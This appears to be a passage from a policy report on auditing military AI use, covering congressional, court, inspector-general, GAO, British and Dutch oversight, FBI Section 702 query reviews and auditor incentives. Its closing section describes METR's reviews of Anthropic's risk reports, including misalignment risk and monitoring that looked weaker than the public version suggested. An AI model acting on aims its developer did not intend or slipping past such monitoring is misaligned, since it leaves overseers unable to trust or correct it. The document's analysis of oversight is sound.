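Congressional committees have no general right to log in to a department's systems. When the Senate intelligence committee investigated the CIA's interrogation programme, its staff read the files on computers the CIA had set up in a building the agency leased. CIA employees later searched the committee's part of the network, and the agency's inspector general concluded that they had acted improperly. An AI auditor working on the military's machines would face the same risk, since the system's administrators could see which requests the auditor opened.

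The Senate intelligence committee can vote to release classified information, and if the president objects, the full Senate decides whether to release it. The Constitution also protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress. To stop a use of military AI outright, Congress would have to pass a law, which takes either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

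### The surveillance court

The FISA court is the only American body of the five that can directly forbid the government to do something. The chief justice appoints its 11 judges from the ordinary federal courts, where they have life tenure, so the president cannot remove them. If the government does not convince a judge that its surveillance is lawful, the judge can refuse approval or require changes.

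The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has no authority over the boat strikes, intelligence gathering under Executive Order 12333, or the purchase of location data, so it would not hear the Laredo case. Under Section 702, it approves the yearly rules for choosing targets and searching what the government collects, but not each target. It has no inspectors and learns of violations mostly when the government reports them.

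The FISA court could still matter a great deal for AI because it approves the rules for searching Section 702 material, and Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use Claude on material collected under FISA. Those rules define a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve communications. An analyst who types in a name has clearly made a query, but it is less clear what the rules require if a model reads 50,000 messages that the system has already retrieved and picks out the people who sound angry with the government. A judge could require the NSA to log that as a search of every American in the set, but only if someone told the court it was happening.

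The public cannot tell whether the court has considered the question. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court approved the Section 702 programme for another year on 17 March 2026, and that a US senator says the court "found major compliance problems". The privacy group EPIC argues that the government had 180 days, until 13 September, to declassify and release the ruling. The office of the director of national intelligence agreed in October to fast-track EPIC's request for the ruling but then stopped replying, and EPIC sued on 24 November. Congress, meanwhile, is deciding whether to renew Section 702.

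### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The board's formal powers suit it to auditing how AI searches Americans' data. It can read classified records in any executive department and interview the staff who use them. To subpoena a company, it has to ask the attorney general to issue the subpoena. But its job is to review what the government does against terrorism. It could examine a model that searches messages for bomb plots, but it could examine the Laredo trace only if the government had treated the smugglers as a terrorist threat.

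The board can do very little at present because it lacks the three members the law requires for a quorum. President Trump removed two members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, in early 2025, which left only Beth Williams, who serves part-time. LeBlanc explained in Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* that Williams can issue statements in her own name but not a report for the board.

LeBlanc and Felten sued. Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them in May 2025 in a *Memorandum Opinion* that described the board as independent and nonpartisan. He wrote that an unlimited power of removal would make its members "beholden to the very authority" they were meant to oversee, according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended his ruling on 1 July while the government appealed. Gregory Katsas, one of the three judges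 who suspended it, later wrote the majority opinion against Anthropic. In October 2025 the court put the appeal on hold to wait for a Supreme Court case about the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

The Supreme Court decided that case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026. It voted six to three to uphold the president's dismissal of a commissioner without cause, overturning a 91-year-old precedent (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). LeBlanc and Felten's case still appears to be undecided. In *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, James (2026) urged the court on 13 November to protect the board.

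The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board still work under rules that its members adopted in October 2024, when the board had a quorum. On 2 April 2026 they issued the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702*, which names Williams as the only member. According to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), Senator Ron Wyden said the report called for more warrantless spying on Americans, and he told people not to "fall for it". A spokesperson for the board called its staff reports professional. They may well be, but a full board would include members from both parties, who could publish a dissent.

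### Could Congress create a stronger auditor?

*Slaughter* makes it very difficult to create a new agency that combines the right to read every military usage record, the power to suspend a model, and members whom the president cannot dismiss. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), the court held that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove the members of such agencies. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Federal Trade Commission "unquestionably exercises executive power" and that the president must therefore control it. Ordering the Army to switch off a model would almost certainly count as executive power too.

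LeBlanc and Felten have a better argument than the trade commissioner had, because their board reads files and writes reports but cannot order anyone to do anything. If they win, Congress might be able to protect an auditor of military AI in the same way, as long as the auditor only investigated and reported.

In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not give executive power to the comptroller general, who heads GAO, because Congress can remove that official. GAO can be independent of the president and read the logs, but the ruling probably bars it from ordering the Pentagon to act on them.

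Judges can give orders and are secure in their jobs, but they can act only when someone brings a case. Congress could let GAO take a narrow class of disputes about military AI to the FISA court or a similar one. GAO could then put its evidence before a judge, although the court might find that GAO lacks standing to sue, as a district court did in Walker v. Cheney.

### Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner

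Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, officials must give the Investigatory Powers Commissioner any document or information the commissioner requires, along with any necessary assistance, which can include access to equipment and computer systems. The prime minister appoints the commissioner, who must be a current or former senior judge, to a three-year term that can be renewed. Both Houses of Parliament must vote to remove a commissioner, except in a few cases, such as a criminal conviction with a prison sentence.

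The commissioner and other judges, called judicial commissioners, can also prevent some uses from starting. For the most intrusive methods, such as interception and hacking, a minister's warrant takes effect only after one of these judges approves it. In an urgent case the operation can start at once, but a judge must review the warrant within three working days and can order the destruction of the material collected. American courts also approve some of these methods, but they do not normally send inspectors afterwards to check how officers used the warrant.

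Some of this oversight covers the military. The chief of defence intelligence can seek warrants under the act, and the commissioner's inspectors visit the Ministry of Defence. An inspector could ask whether a model had searched intercepted messages beyond what the warrant allowed. But the commissioner does not review targeting under the law of armed conflict. Under the act, the commissioner must also not "unduly impede the operational effectiveness" of the armed forces.

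British intelligence services such as MI5 need authorisation, normally approved by a judicial commissioner, to keep and search a large dataset about people most of whom are of no interest to them, however they obtained it. That would cover a file of phone locations bought from a broker, like the Laredo file. The rule applies only to the intelligence services, so an army unit that bought the same file would not need this approval, though data protection law would still apply.

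The commissioner reports to the prime minister every year. The prime minister must publish the report but can leave out passages on national security grounds after consulting the commissioner.

### The Dutch review committee

CTIVD has broader access. Its investigators can log in to the systems of the Dutch civilian and military intelligence services, AIVD and MIVD, and search the data directly. They can also enter the services' offices and question witnesses under oath. If a Dutch analyst had run a search like the one in Laredo, an investigator could find the search, open the order, compare the two and look for the list of recipients before asking the analyst anything.

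For most of its history, the committee could only report its findings. The responsible minister had to respond and send the report to parliament, with any secret details in an annex for the members entitled to read it. Since July 2024, a temporary law has allowed the committee to order the services to stop certain operations and destroy data, mainly in investigations of countries that run hacking campaigns against the Netherlands. The services can appeal these orders to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. A separate committee reviews many intrusive methods before the services may use them.

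This authority covers only the two intelligence services, not the rest of the armed forces. During the Covid pandemic in 2020, the Dutch army set up the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre, which gathered information about Dutch society without a proper legal basis. The unit was part of the army, not MIVD, so it was outside CTIVD's normal remit. The newspaper NRC exposed the unit, and the defence minister halted its work.

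The same gap would affect military AI. If MIVD and an artillery brigade used the same model on the same servers, CTIVD could read the intelligence analysts' requests but would have no general right to read the brigade's. An American version would do better to tie the auditor's access to the model, so that the auditor could read the log of every unit that used it.

The Pentagon could copy the committee's method without a new law by giving its inspector general a read-only account on each classified AI system. The inspector general is already entitled to the records, so the account would mainly let the office get them without asking for each one. Hegseth could still veto an audit of operations or intelligence, but he would have to do so openly.

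### What a private auditor would need

A private auditor might have better technical skills than any of these bodies, since it could hire people who have built frontier models. But it would start with no legal powers, so a contract would have to grant it every power that an inspector general has by statute.

The firm's first obstacle would be finding a sponsor for its clearance. If OpenAI or the command under audit sponsored it, the firm would depend on a party it was supposed to check.

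The inspector general would be a better sponsor, and may hire private firms for audits under the same section of the U.S. Code that grants access to records. The contract could assign the auditors to check whether a particular model is being used lawfully, which would give them a need-to-know for the orders and approvals as well as the usage records. The inspector general could subpoena any company that refused to cooperate. The Secretary could also veto the arrangement, and it could be disrupted if the inspector general who signed the contract left or was removed.

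If Congress wanted an auditor outside the department, GAO could hire the experts. They would have better job security there, but they would also face GAO's difficulty getting intelligence records.

The auditor would also need the cooperation of every company that holds part of the evidence. The Pentagon could use each company's contract to require the developer, the cloud host and the integrator to give the auditor read-only access and preserve records during an audit. Without such a clause, an integrator could reasonably say that it had no permission to show its customer's work to an outsider.

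Auditors need protection from more than early termination of their contract. The Pentagon could leave the contract in force but end their access to a special access programme, or it could let the contract expire and hire a friendlier firm. A fixed term of perhaps five years would help, with the fee set aside in advance and a short list of grounds for early termination. The contract should also require the Pentagon to give the armed services committees its reasons whenever it suspends an auditor's clearance or closes a programme to the team. The firm should have to give up other work for the Pentagon and the developers during the term, since a firm hoping to win a $50 million software contract from the command it was auditing would have good reason to write a lenient report.

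Finally, the auditor needs to report to someone besides the command, which could file away a classified report that no one else receives. Federal law already requires agency heads to decide within six months what to do about recommendations from auditors outside the government, but the contract should require the auditor to send the full report to the inspector general and the defence committees at the same time as to the command. It should also require a short unclassified version giving the number of cases the auditor examined, the number in which it found a breach, and the number it could not decide because someone had withheld a record.

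## What outside audits have found

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reports the results of a two-year audit of how the Pentagon oversees its AI projects. GAO learned a good deal about management, but it did not set out to establish whether anyone had used a model unlawfully. The fullest public example of that kind of checking comes from the FBI, where government lawyers have spent years reviewing whether searches of secret surveillance data were lawful.

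### GAO's survey of ten projects

GAO measured the projects against the Pentagon's own "Responsible AI" policy. The policy is based on six tenets from a 2021 memo, which call for department-wide oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The tenets aren't binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the memo signaled what the department thought should happen but was "not a department instruction".

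Between June and August 2025, GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, including the Army, the Defense Intelligence Agency and Special Operations Command. Each answered questions about one AI project. Some of the projects identify targets on the battlefield, and others process surveillance data or help with tactical decisions.

Six of the ten respondents had identified risks in using their project in an operational environment. That is probably the better answer, because any tool that proposes targets carries risks. Czyz noted that some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain why the other four had identified none.

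Four respondents said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) puts this more strongly, saying that no requirement matched the tenets. Requirements are the specifications a supplier has to meet, so if none of them mentions monitoring, the supplier has little reason to build it in.

Seven respondents said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. These answers matter most for later checks on unlawful use, because an office with no plan to monitor a system may also have no plan to keep its records. But the seven may have meant monitoring for accuracy, such as whether a model still distinguishes trucks from tanks, which would not reveal whether an analyst had a valid order.

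The existing oversight was partly on paper. Nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so, but only seven had done the same for oversight activities.

Two other responses concern obstacles an auditor would face on a classified network. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Marine Corps told GAO that the department's Responsible AI tools were unavailable in the classified environment. The Air Force said its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics.

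The survey is good evidence about policy, staffing and plans in these ten cases. GAO warned that the survey could not show how common the problems are across the department. Officials there counted 378 AI projects in February 2026 and thought the real number was higher. The survey closed four months before the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, so it provides little evidence of how staff now use the portal's chatbots.

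It also cannot show whether any particular use was lawful. An office with a charter, a full staff and a monitoring plan could still have an analyst who traced phones for a friend in the sheriff's office, and an office without them might never have broken the law. To judge the Laredo search, GAO would have had to examine the search itself and compare it with the order.

### Three people for the whole department

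The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) oversees Responsible AI. In 2023 the department authorised ten posts for this work, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the CDAO had filled three, and its officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. The department had listed 64 tasks for carrying out its Responsible AI policy, and 29 were unfinished in April 2026.

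A council that was supposed to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO they had run into problems during those months that the council could have helped with.

The office has also lost standing. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved it from the deputy secretary's direct supervision to that of the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". Supporters said the move would bring AI from the laboratory to the battlefield faster. The under secretary, Emil Michael, who pressed Anthropic to drop its restrictions, now supervises the staff responsible for safe use.

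GAO recommended that the CDAO write a charter for the council, setting out its duties and how often it must meet, and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both by email but had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after the report was published. Its record on older recommendations is a better guide to whether it will follow through. It partly agreed with an earlier recommendation to set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce, and promised progress by September 2026. GAO still listed that recommendation as open in September 2025, having received no further information. In its October report, GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out such earlier recommendations.

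Hegseth's priorities make quick action unlikely. In a January speech quoted by NPR, he said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". His AI strategy of the same month also redefined part of the policy, as GAO notes, so that Responsible AI now means using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military work. An auditor who measures a project against Responsible AI could therefore count a developer's red line as a fault.

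### Earlier audits and the missing list

The Pentagon's inspector general reached similar conclusions two years earlier, in a 2024 evaluation of the effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). It found that the CDAO was late in producing an AI policy and a plan for carrying out the department's AI strategy. The delay left the office's role unclear and caused confusion with the chief information officer. The Pentagon responded with a newly approved plan and said it was revising its guidance. Robert Storch, then the inspector general, called the evaluation "an important first step" and expected to do more work on AI, but President Trump removed him about two months later.

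GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 AI purchases by government agencies, four of them by the Pentagon, and reviewed 44 contracts and agreements. GAO found that the agencies were not systematically recording what they had learned, for example about contract terms on data rights or testing. It recommended that they start, and the Pentagon agreed. Better records could help the next negotiator ask for a clause on usage logs, but they would not show what anyone did with the model.

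To choose the four Pentagon purchases, GAO's staff worked with officials to review a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. Most agencies must publish an inventory of their AI, but the Pentagon does not have to. In 2022 GAO found that the department's inventory left out classified activities, so the later list was an improvement. Auditors need a complete list before sampling, because they can't sample records from systems they don't know about.

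### How lawyers check the FBI's searches

The FBI receives part of what the government collects under Section 702, the foreign surveillance law. In 2024 it received material on about 3.7% of the government's targets. That material includes messages to and from Americans, and agents can search it by name, phone number or email address. The most detailed account of how the government checks these searches is the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). (The DOJ is the Justice Department, to which the FBI belongs.)

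Suppose an agent is investigating a foreign spy and wants to search for messages involving an engineer in Ohio. The FBI's main system leaves out Section 702 material unless the agent chooses to include it. The agent must then mark the engineer's name as identifying an American and write down the facts that make the search likely to find foreign intelligence. An FBI lawyer must approve the search first, except in some emergencies, and the agent enters the lawyer's name and the date. The FBI must keep a record of the search term, the date, the agent and the written reason.

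Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division then check the search. During the year the inspector general studied, they began each week by reviewing the previous week's searches about Americans, and they read every one. They asked whether the agent was looking for foreign intelligence, whether specific facts supported the search, and whether it was narrow enough to avoid retrieving unnecessary material. They also checked that the agent had followed the procedures, such as getting approval. They read samples of the searches marked as not about Americans.

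If the lawyers find a breach, they must report it to the FISA court, and they also report it to Congress. The attorney general is in charge of both the lawyers and the FBI, so this stage resembles internal oversight. The court is the independent check, because the government needs its approval for the search rules every year.

### What the checks found

The lawyers found few serious problems in the first years after Congress passed Section 702 in 2008. From about 2016 they found more and more improper searches, and they attributed many of them to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the legal test. Agents could also search for thousands of people at once by giving a single reason, so one bad decision could produce thousands of improper searches.

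In 2018 the FISA court found that the FBI's search rules, as agents applied them, did not satisfy the statute or the Fourth Amendment. It also criticised the FBI for not requiring a written reason for each search, as the CIA and the NSA already did. The FBI began requiring one the next year but let agents choose it from a drop-down menu. Improper searches continued, including one batch on people arrested in connection with the protests of summer 2020 and another on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

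The inspector general's report gives these counts.

| Period | What the lawyers reviewed | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Some of the FBI's searches | More than 60,000 with the wrong label, over 90% of them searches about Americans marked as something else |
| 2022 and 2023 | Some of the FBI's searches | Several thousand breaches |
| April 2024 to April 2025 | About 9,089 searches marked as about Americans | 127 breaches, including 68 searches that failed the legal test |
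| May and June 2024 | A random sample of 498 searches marked as not about Americans | 4 breaches, including 2 searches that were about Americans |
| April 2024 to January 2025, for periods of 60 to 90 days | 10,667 searches marked as not about Americans, from 18 field offices and one headquarters division | 149 breaches, including 64 searches that were about Americans |

The rows don't measure quite the same thing, since the lawyers reviewed different shares of the searches and the first row counts only labelling errors. But the improvement is too large for these differences to explain all of it. The 127 breaches were 1.4% of the searches reviewed. Of the 68 that failed the legal test, 37 had typing errors, 13 were too broad, and 18 lacked enough supporting facts.

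Changes to the software probably account for much of the improvement. Until 2021, the FBI's systems included Section 702 material in every search unless the agent opted out, so agents often searched it without knowing it. In the summer of 2021, the FBI reversed the default, so that agents had to opt in. It also began to require a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches, and later for every batch. In their 2023 reviews, the Justice Department lawyers found no large batches that failed the legal test.

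The FBI replaced the drop-down menu in the autumn of 2021, after the court doubted that choosing a stock reason amounted to a "written statement of facts". Agents then had to explain each search about an American in their own words. The court also doubted some of the FBI's figures. When the government reported that the FBI had gone three months without searching for an American solely to find evidence of a crime, the court said this "strains credulity".

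In 2023 the FBI introduced escalating penalties for agents who repeatedly broke the rules through negligence. A 2024 law, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, made many of these changes permanent and added more. It required approval before almost every search about an American, and an audit of every such search within 180 days. It also banned most searches made only to find evidence of a crime.

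One person working from outdated guidance was responsible for 37 of the 66 searches about Americans that the lawyers found under the wrong label in 2024 and 2025. Another person ran 43 improper searches to clear out spam. Because one careless user can account for most of the breaches, a reviewer of military records should look at each user's searches together as well as drawing a random sample.

The inspector general relied on the lawyers' judgements rather than rechecking individual searches. The report covers only one year under the new law, and the inspector general declined to conclude that the FBI's problems were over, but credited oversight with bringing the earlier ones to light. The FISA court would have had much less to criticise if nobody had reviewed the searches.

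### Searches that nobody counted

The figures for 2024 and 2025 have a serious gap. After a search, agents could filter the results to particular people, some of them Americans. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the government did not at first regard this filtering as a separate search, but the Justice Department later decided that it was one. By then the FBI had neither counted these searches nor recorded the reasons for them. The Brennan Center adds that agents had not obtained the required approvals. Justice Department lawyers learned of the filter in August 2024, and the department later told the court that it had switched the filter off in early 2025.

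The 1.4% breach rate therefore applies only to searches that agents had logged as searches about Americans. Just Security, another legal publication, argues that the true number of searches and compliance rate for 2024 and 2025 remain unknown. The government's fact sheet *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) gives a 98.9% compliance rate, but this too covers only searches that the FBI identified and the lawyers reviewed. Nobody checked the filtered searches at the time, so it would be unfair to assume that most were improper.

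The filter is a close precedent for language models, which can also narrow the results of an earlier search. If choosing a name from a menu counts as a new search, asking a model to choose the names probably should too. The people who run a military log would need to settle this before analysts get the tool. Otherwise the log could omit a whole class of searches, as the FBI's did while reviewers were reading it carefully.

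### Fewer searches and fewer auditors

The number of recorded searches about Americans has fallen sharply. The FBI reported 119,383 in 2022, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Newsday (2025) reported that the total fell to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024. It then rose to 7,413 in 2025. (These totals count a repeated search once, unlike the lawyers' figure of 9,089.) Some of the fall may be because agents stopped running improper searches. But several FBI and Justice Department officials told the inspector general they feared that agents were now avoiding proper searches too and could miss a threat. A military audit could likewise discourage proper uses of an AI tool, or push users towards a tool with no log.

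The FBI's own audit office has fared badly. In 2020 Attorney General William Barr authorised the office, led by an assistant director, to conduct routine checks on FISA searches. It built tools that gave managers almost immediate information on their staff's searches, and after the 2024 law, it and the Justice Department's lawyers audited every logged search about an American. But it always had more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025 its staff learned that the FBI planned to merge the office into its Inspection Division and abolish the assistant director's post. The assistant director resigned in April. The Justice Department had not yet approved the change when the inspector general reported in October.

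The inspector general thought the two teams were duplicating each other's work and that the FBI's auditors lacked the expertise to do it alone. The report recommended that the Justice Department's lawyers keep reading every search about an American. Their legal duty to do so ended no later than 20 April 2026, because Congress had set an expiry date.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. Surveillance continues because the FISA court approved another year of it in March, and the Brennan Center calculates that this approval runs until 17 March 2027. The court approves the FBI's search rules in the same yearly process, so they presumably remain in force too. The administration wants Congress to restore the law. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* on 18 November that supporters hoped to restore it through the annual defence bill before a new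 Democratic majority took over. More than 25 civil society groups oppose that plan and want the government to get a court order before it searches for an American's messages. Congress had not settled either question by 18 November.

### What a military AI log would need

The FBI's method would work better for the Laredo search than for an airstrike. A reviewer can ask whether an analyst had a proper reason to trace a phone, much as Justice Department lawyers ask whether an agent had a reason to search for a name. For a strike, a reviewer could confirm little more than that someone had estimated casualties and a lawyer had approved the strike beforehand.

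The military would first have to decide what counts as a search. FISA's definition depends on search terms, but an analyst can ask a model for everyone who seems likely to join a protest without entering a name. The log should treat any request that picks people out of a dataset as a search, even if the model already has the data. It should also record how many people each request covered, because otherwise a search as large as the FBI's batches could appear as a single request.

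The system would need to have users mark whether a search concerned Americans. Phone location files often contain only device numbers, so the military would need a presumption for unclear cases, as the FBI has for people whose status is unknown. It might presume that a phone that spends most nights in Texas belongs to an American. Reviewers should also sample searches marked as foreign, because the FBI's lawyers found searches about Americans mislabeled that way.

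For each search about Americans, the user should have to enter a reason in their own words, the order number and the approving lawyer's name before the model will run it. AI agents complicate this because an officer might give an agent one task and one reason, and the agent might then run 300 searches in an hour. The FBI had trouble when its employees applied a shared reason to a whole batch without considering each name. A military log should link every search to the officer's original instruction, so that a reviewer can see which of the 300 searches that instruction justified.

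Reviewers and users also need the same written test for what is acceptable. For years the FBI and the Justice Department disagreed about what made a search acceptable, and the court named this as one cause of the breaches. OpenAI and the Pentagon could easily disagree in the same way about what "tracking" means. The log would also have to be kept for longer than the time allowed for review, which was up to 180 days for the FBI's searches.

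The number of requests would also be a problem. The Justice Department's lawyers could read every logged search about an American because there were only about 9,000 in a year, but a large command could send a model that many requests in a day. Auditors could realistically review every request only within a narrow class, such as searches of purchased data about Americans, and would have to sample the rest.

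The military would also need someone to receive the reports, since the FISA court would not hear the Laredo case. Congress could require the Pentagon to report each breach to the defence committees and the inspector general. Unlike the court, these bodies could not refuse to approve the next year's rules, but they would learn of breaches without having to know what to ask for.

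## Comparing and combining embedded staff and outside auditors

The Justice Department's lawyers could judge the FBI's searches because they had both the log and the agent's written reason for each search. Nobody is certain to have both for military AI. An embedded engineer is more likely to see how someone used the model, but an inspector general has a stronger claim to the orders and approvals behind that use.

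The table compares four kinds of checker under current American law and the public terms of OpenAI's agreement. The last column assumes that the Pentagon's inspector general has hired the private firm, because a firm without a sponsor would have no access.

| | Embedded engineer | Pentagon inspector general | GAO | Cleared private auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeliness | Same day, if the engineer's task touches the use | Weeks or months after a complaint | Often a year or more | Months, or continuous if the contract provides for it |
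| Technical skill | High, with knowledge of the particular system | Some, and can hire more | Some, and can hire more | High, if it recruits people who have built frontier models |
| Access to logs | Whatever the task and contract allow | The Pentagon's by right, a company's by subpoena | By right, but hard to enforce for intelligence | Whatever the contract grants |
| Access to legal files | None by right | Yes, unless the Secretary forbids the audit | Yes, but the president can keep some legal advice from it | Whatever the inspector general can share |
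| Power to compel | None | Subpoenas outside the federal government | Can sue for some records | None of its own |
| Power to stop a use | None, though the employer may control a classifier that can | None | None | None |
| Independence | Works for the supplier and depends on the customer for access | Legal safeguards, but the president can remove the office-holder | Strong, since it answers to Congress | Depends on who appoints, pays and can dismiss it |
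| Freedom to publish | None on classified matters | Unclassified findings | Unclassified findings | Whatever the contract and secrecy rules allow |

Embedded engineers would compare better with outside auditors if the redacted "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's contract gives the company's staff rights that it has not described.

### Who could settle the Laredo case

An engineer with access to the usage record could find out within an hour what the analyst asked for, what program the model wrote and which 212 devices it returned. The engineer could also test the program for errors, such as reading the timestamps in the wrong time zone, which would make it pick out phones that were at the warehouse in the middle of the day instead of at night. An inspector general could obtain the same record but might need a specialist to notice such an error.

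Finding out where the file came from is a job for an auditor, because the file itself does not show it. The inspector general can read the purchase contract and subpoena the broker to learn which apps supplied the data. GAO could start from the payment, but it would have more trouble getting the broker's records.

The engineer usually can't see what the order says, since the usage record may contain only its number. Unless Hegseth forbade the audit, the inspector general could read the order and the lawyer's approval and see that they covered a different warehouse. GAO could request the same papers but might be unable to enforce the request if they concerned intelligence work. A private auditor could read them only if its contract with the inspector general covered them.

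To find out who received the list, the inspector general could search the Army's email and probably subpoena the sheriff's copy. If the analyst read the list out over the phone, there may be no copy, and the best evidence might be testimony from an engineer who heard the analyst mention the favour over lunch.

With these facts, an inspector general could report a probable breach and, if a crime seemed likely, tell the attorney general. Only a court, not any of the four checkers, could give a binding answer on whether the Fourth Amendment allowed the Army to buy the file.

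The inspector general could therefore establish most of the case, but would first need a reason to look at one search among perhaps a million. The engineer's suspicion could provide that reason, but the engineer would need the inspector general to confirm it, because the engineer could not lawfully read the document that would do so.

### What happens when the audited party pays

It is easier to compare checkers' legal powers than to know how they will behave when the customer would prefer a different answer. The best experimental evidence on this behavior comes from factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial that they ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

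Since 1996, Gujarat had required certain highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the plant chose and paid. As safeguards, the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when properly measuring the pollution at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. The obvious explanation is that auditors were not taking all the measurements.

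The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and the researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report concluded. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the fee also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

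Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of plants under the old rules. At these plants, 29% of audits falsely reported readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, presumably because much lower ones would have looked suspicious. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant.

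Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more truthfully when the plant did not choose or pay it. The improvement therefore did not come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, cut it most.

The trial changed assignment, pay and checking together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. For example, random checks achieve little if a plant can still hire an auditor known for leniency. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

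An embedded engineer is in some ways in a worse position than the old Gujarat auditors, who at least had a formal duty to report violations. The Pentagon pays the engineer's employer, can end the engineer's access, and can buy the next model from a competitor. There is no evidence that any embedded engineer has given a false assurance, but the Gujarat trial is a good reason not to rely on individual honesty when every incentive favours a reassuring answer.

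The method transfers well to facts that a second person can check. For example, a separate team could read a sample of the orders an engineer had accepted and see whether they named the right warehouse. It transfers badly to legal judgements, because two honest lawyers may disagree about whether tracing 212 phones is "deliberate tracking", and it would be a mistake to cut one's pay for disagreeing with the other. The effect on the plants also depended on a regulator that could punish them. If nobody acted on an audit of military AI, better reports might not change how anyone used the AI.

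### Inviting an evaluator into the company

AI developers have begun to let outside evaluators read their internal records, though on civilian matters. METR, the non-profit that studied Claude conversations in Anthropic's pilot, has reviewed several of the company's reports on the risks of its models.

In May 2026 METR (2026) published an external review of the part of Anthropic's February report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research well enough to cause a catastrophe. METR agreed that this risk was very low but considered the report's evidence inadequate. Because it had the raw answers to a staff survey, METR also found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no", which is an easy mistake to make in good faith.

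Anthropic's next report, the August *Risk Report* (2026), assessed the danger from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this assessment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the company's internal version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

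A reviewer who had read only the published report would have rated the monitoring more highly. A military auditor would be in the same position if they read only a command's summary of its flagged requests, and not the requests themselves.

Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Akinai (2026) reported for a Japanese news site that the terms soon changed, and that from mid-October Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

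Anthropic kept a right to redact. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. But METR had secured the right to say that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers knew that evidence was missing, although they could not check it.

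The extra access mattered again. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. Gyges cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and notes that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison makes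 the evaluators' position sound stronger than it is, because a bank cannot remove its supervisor.

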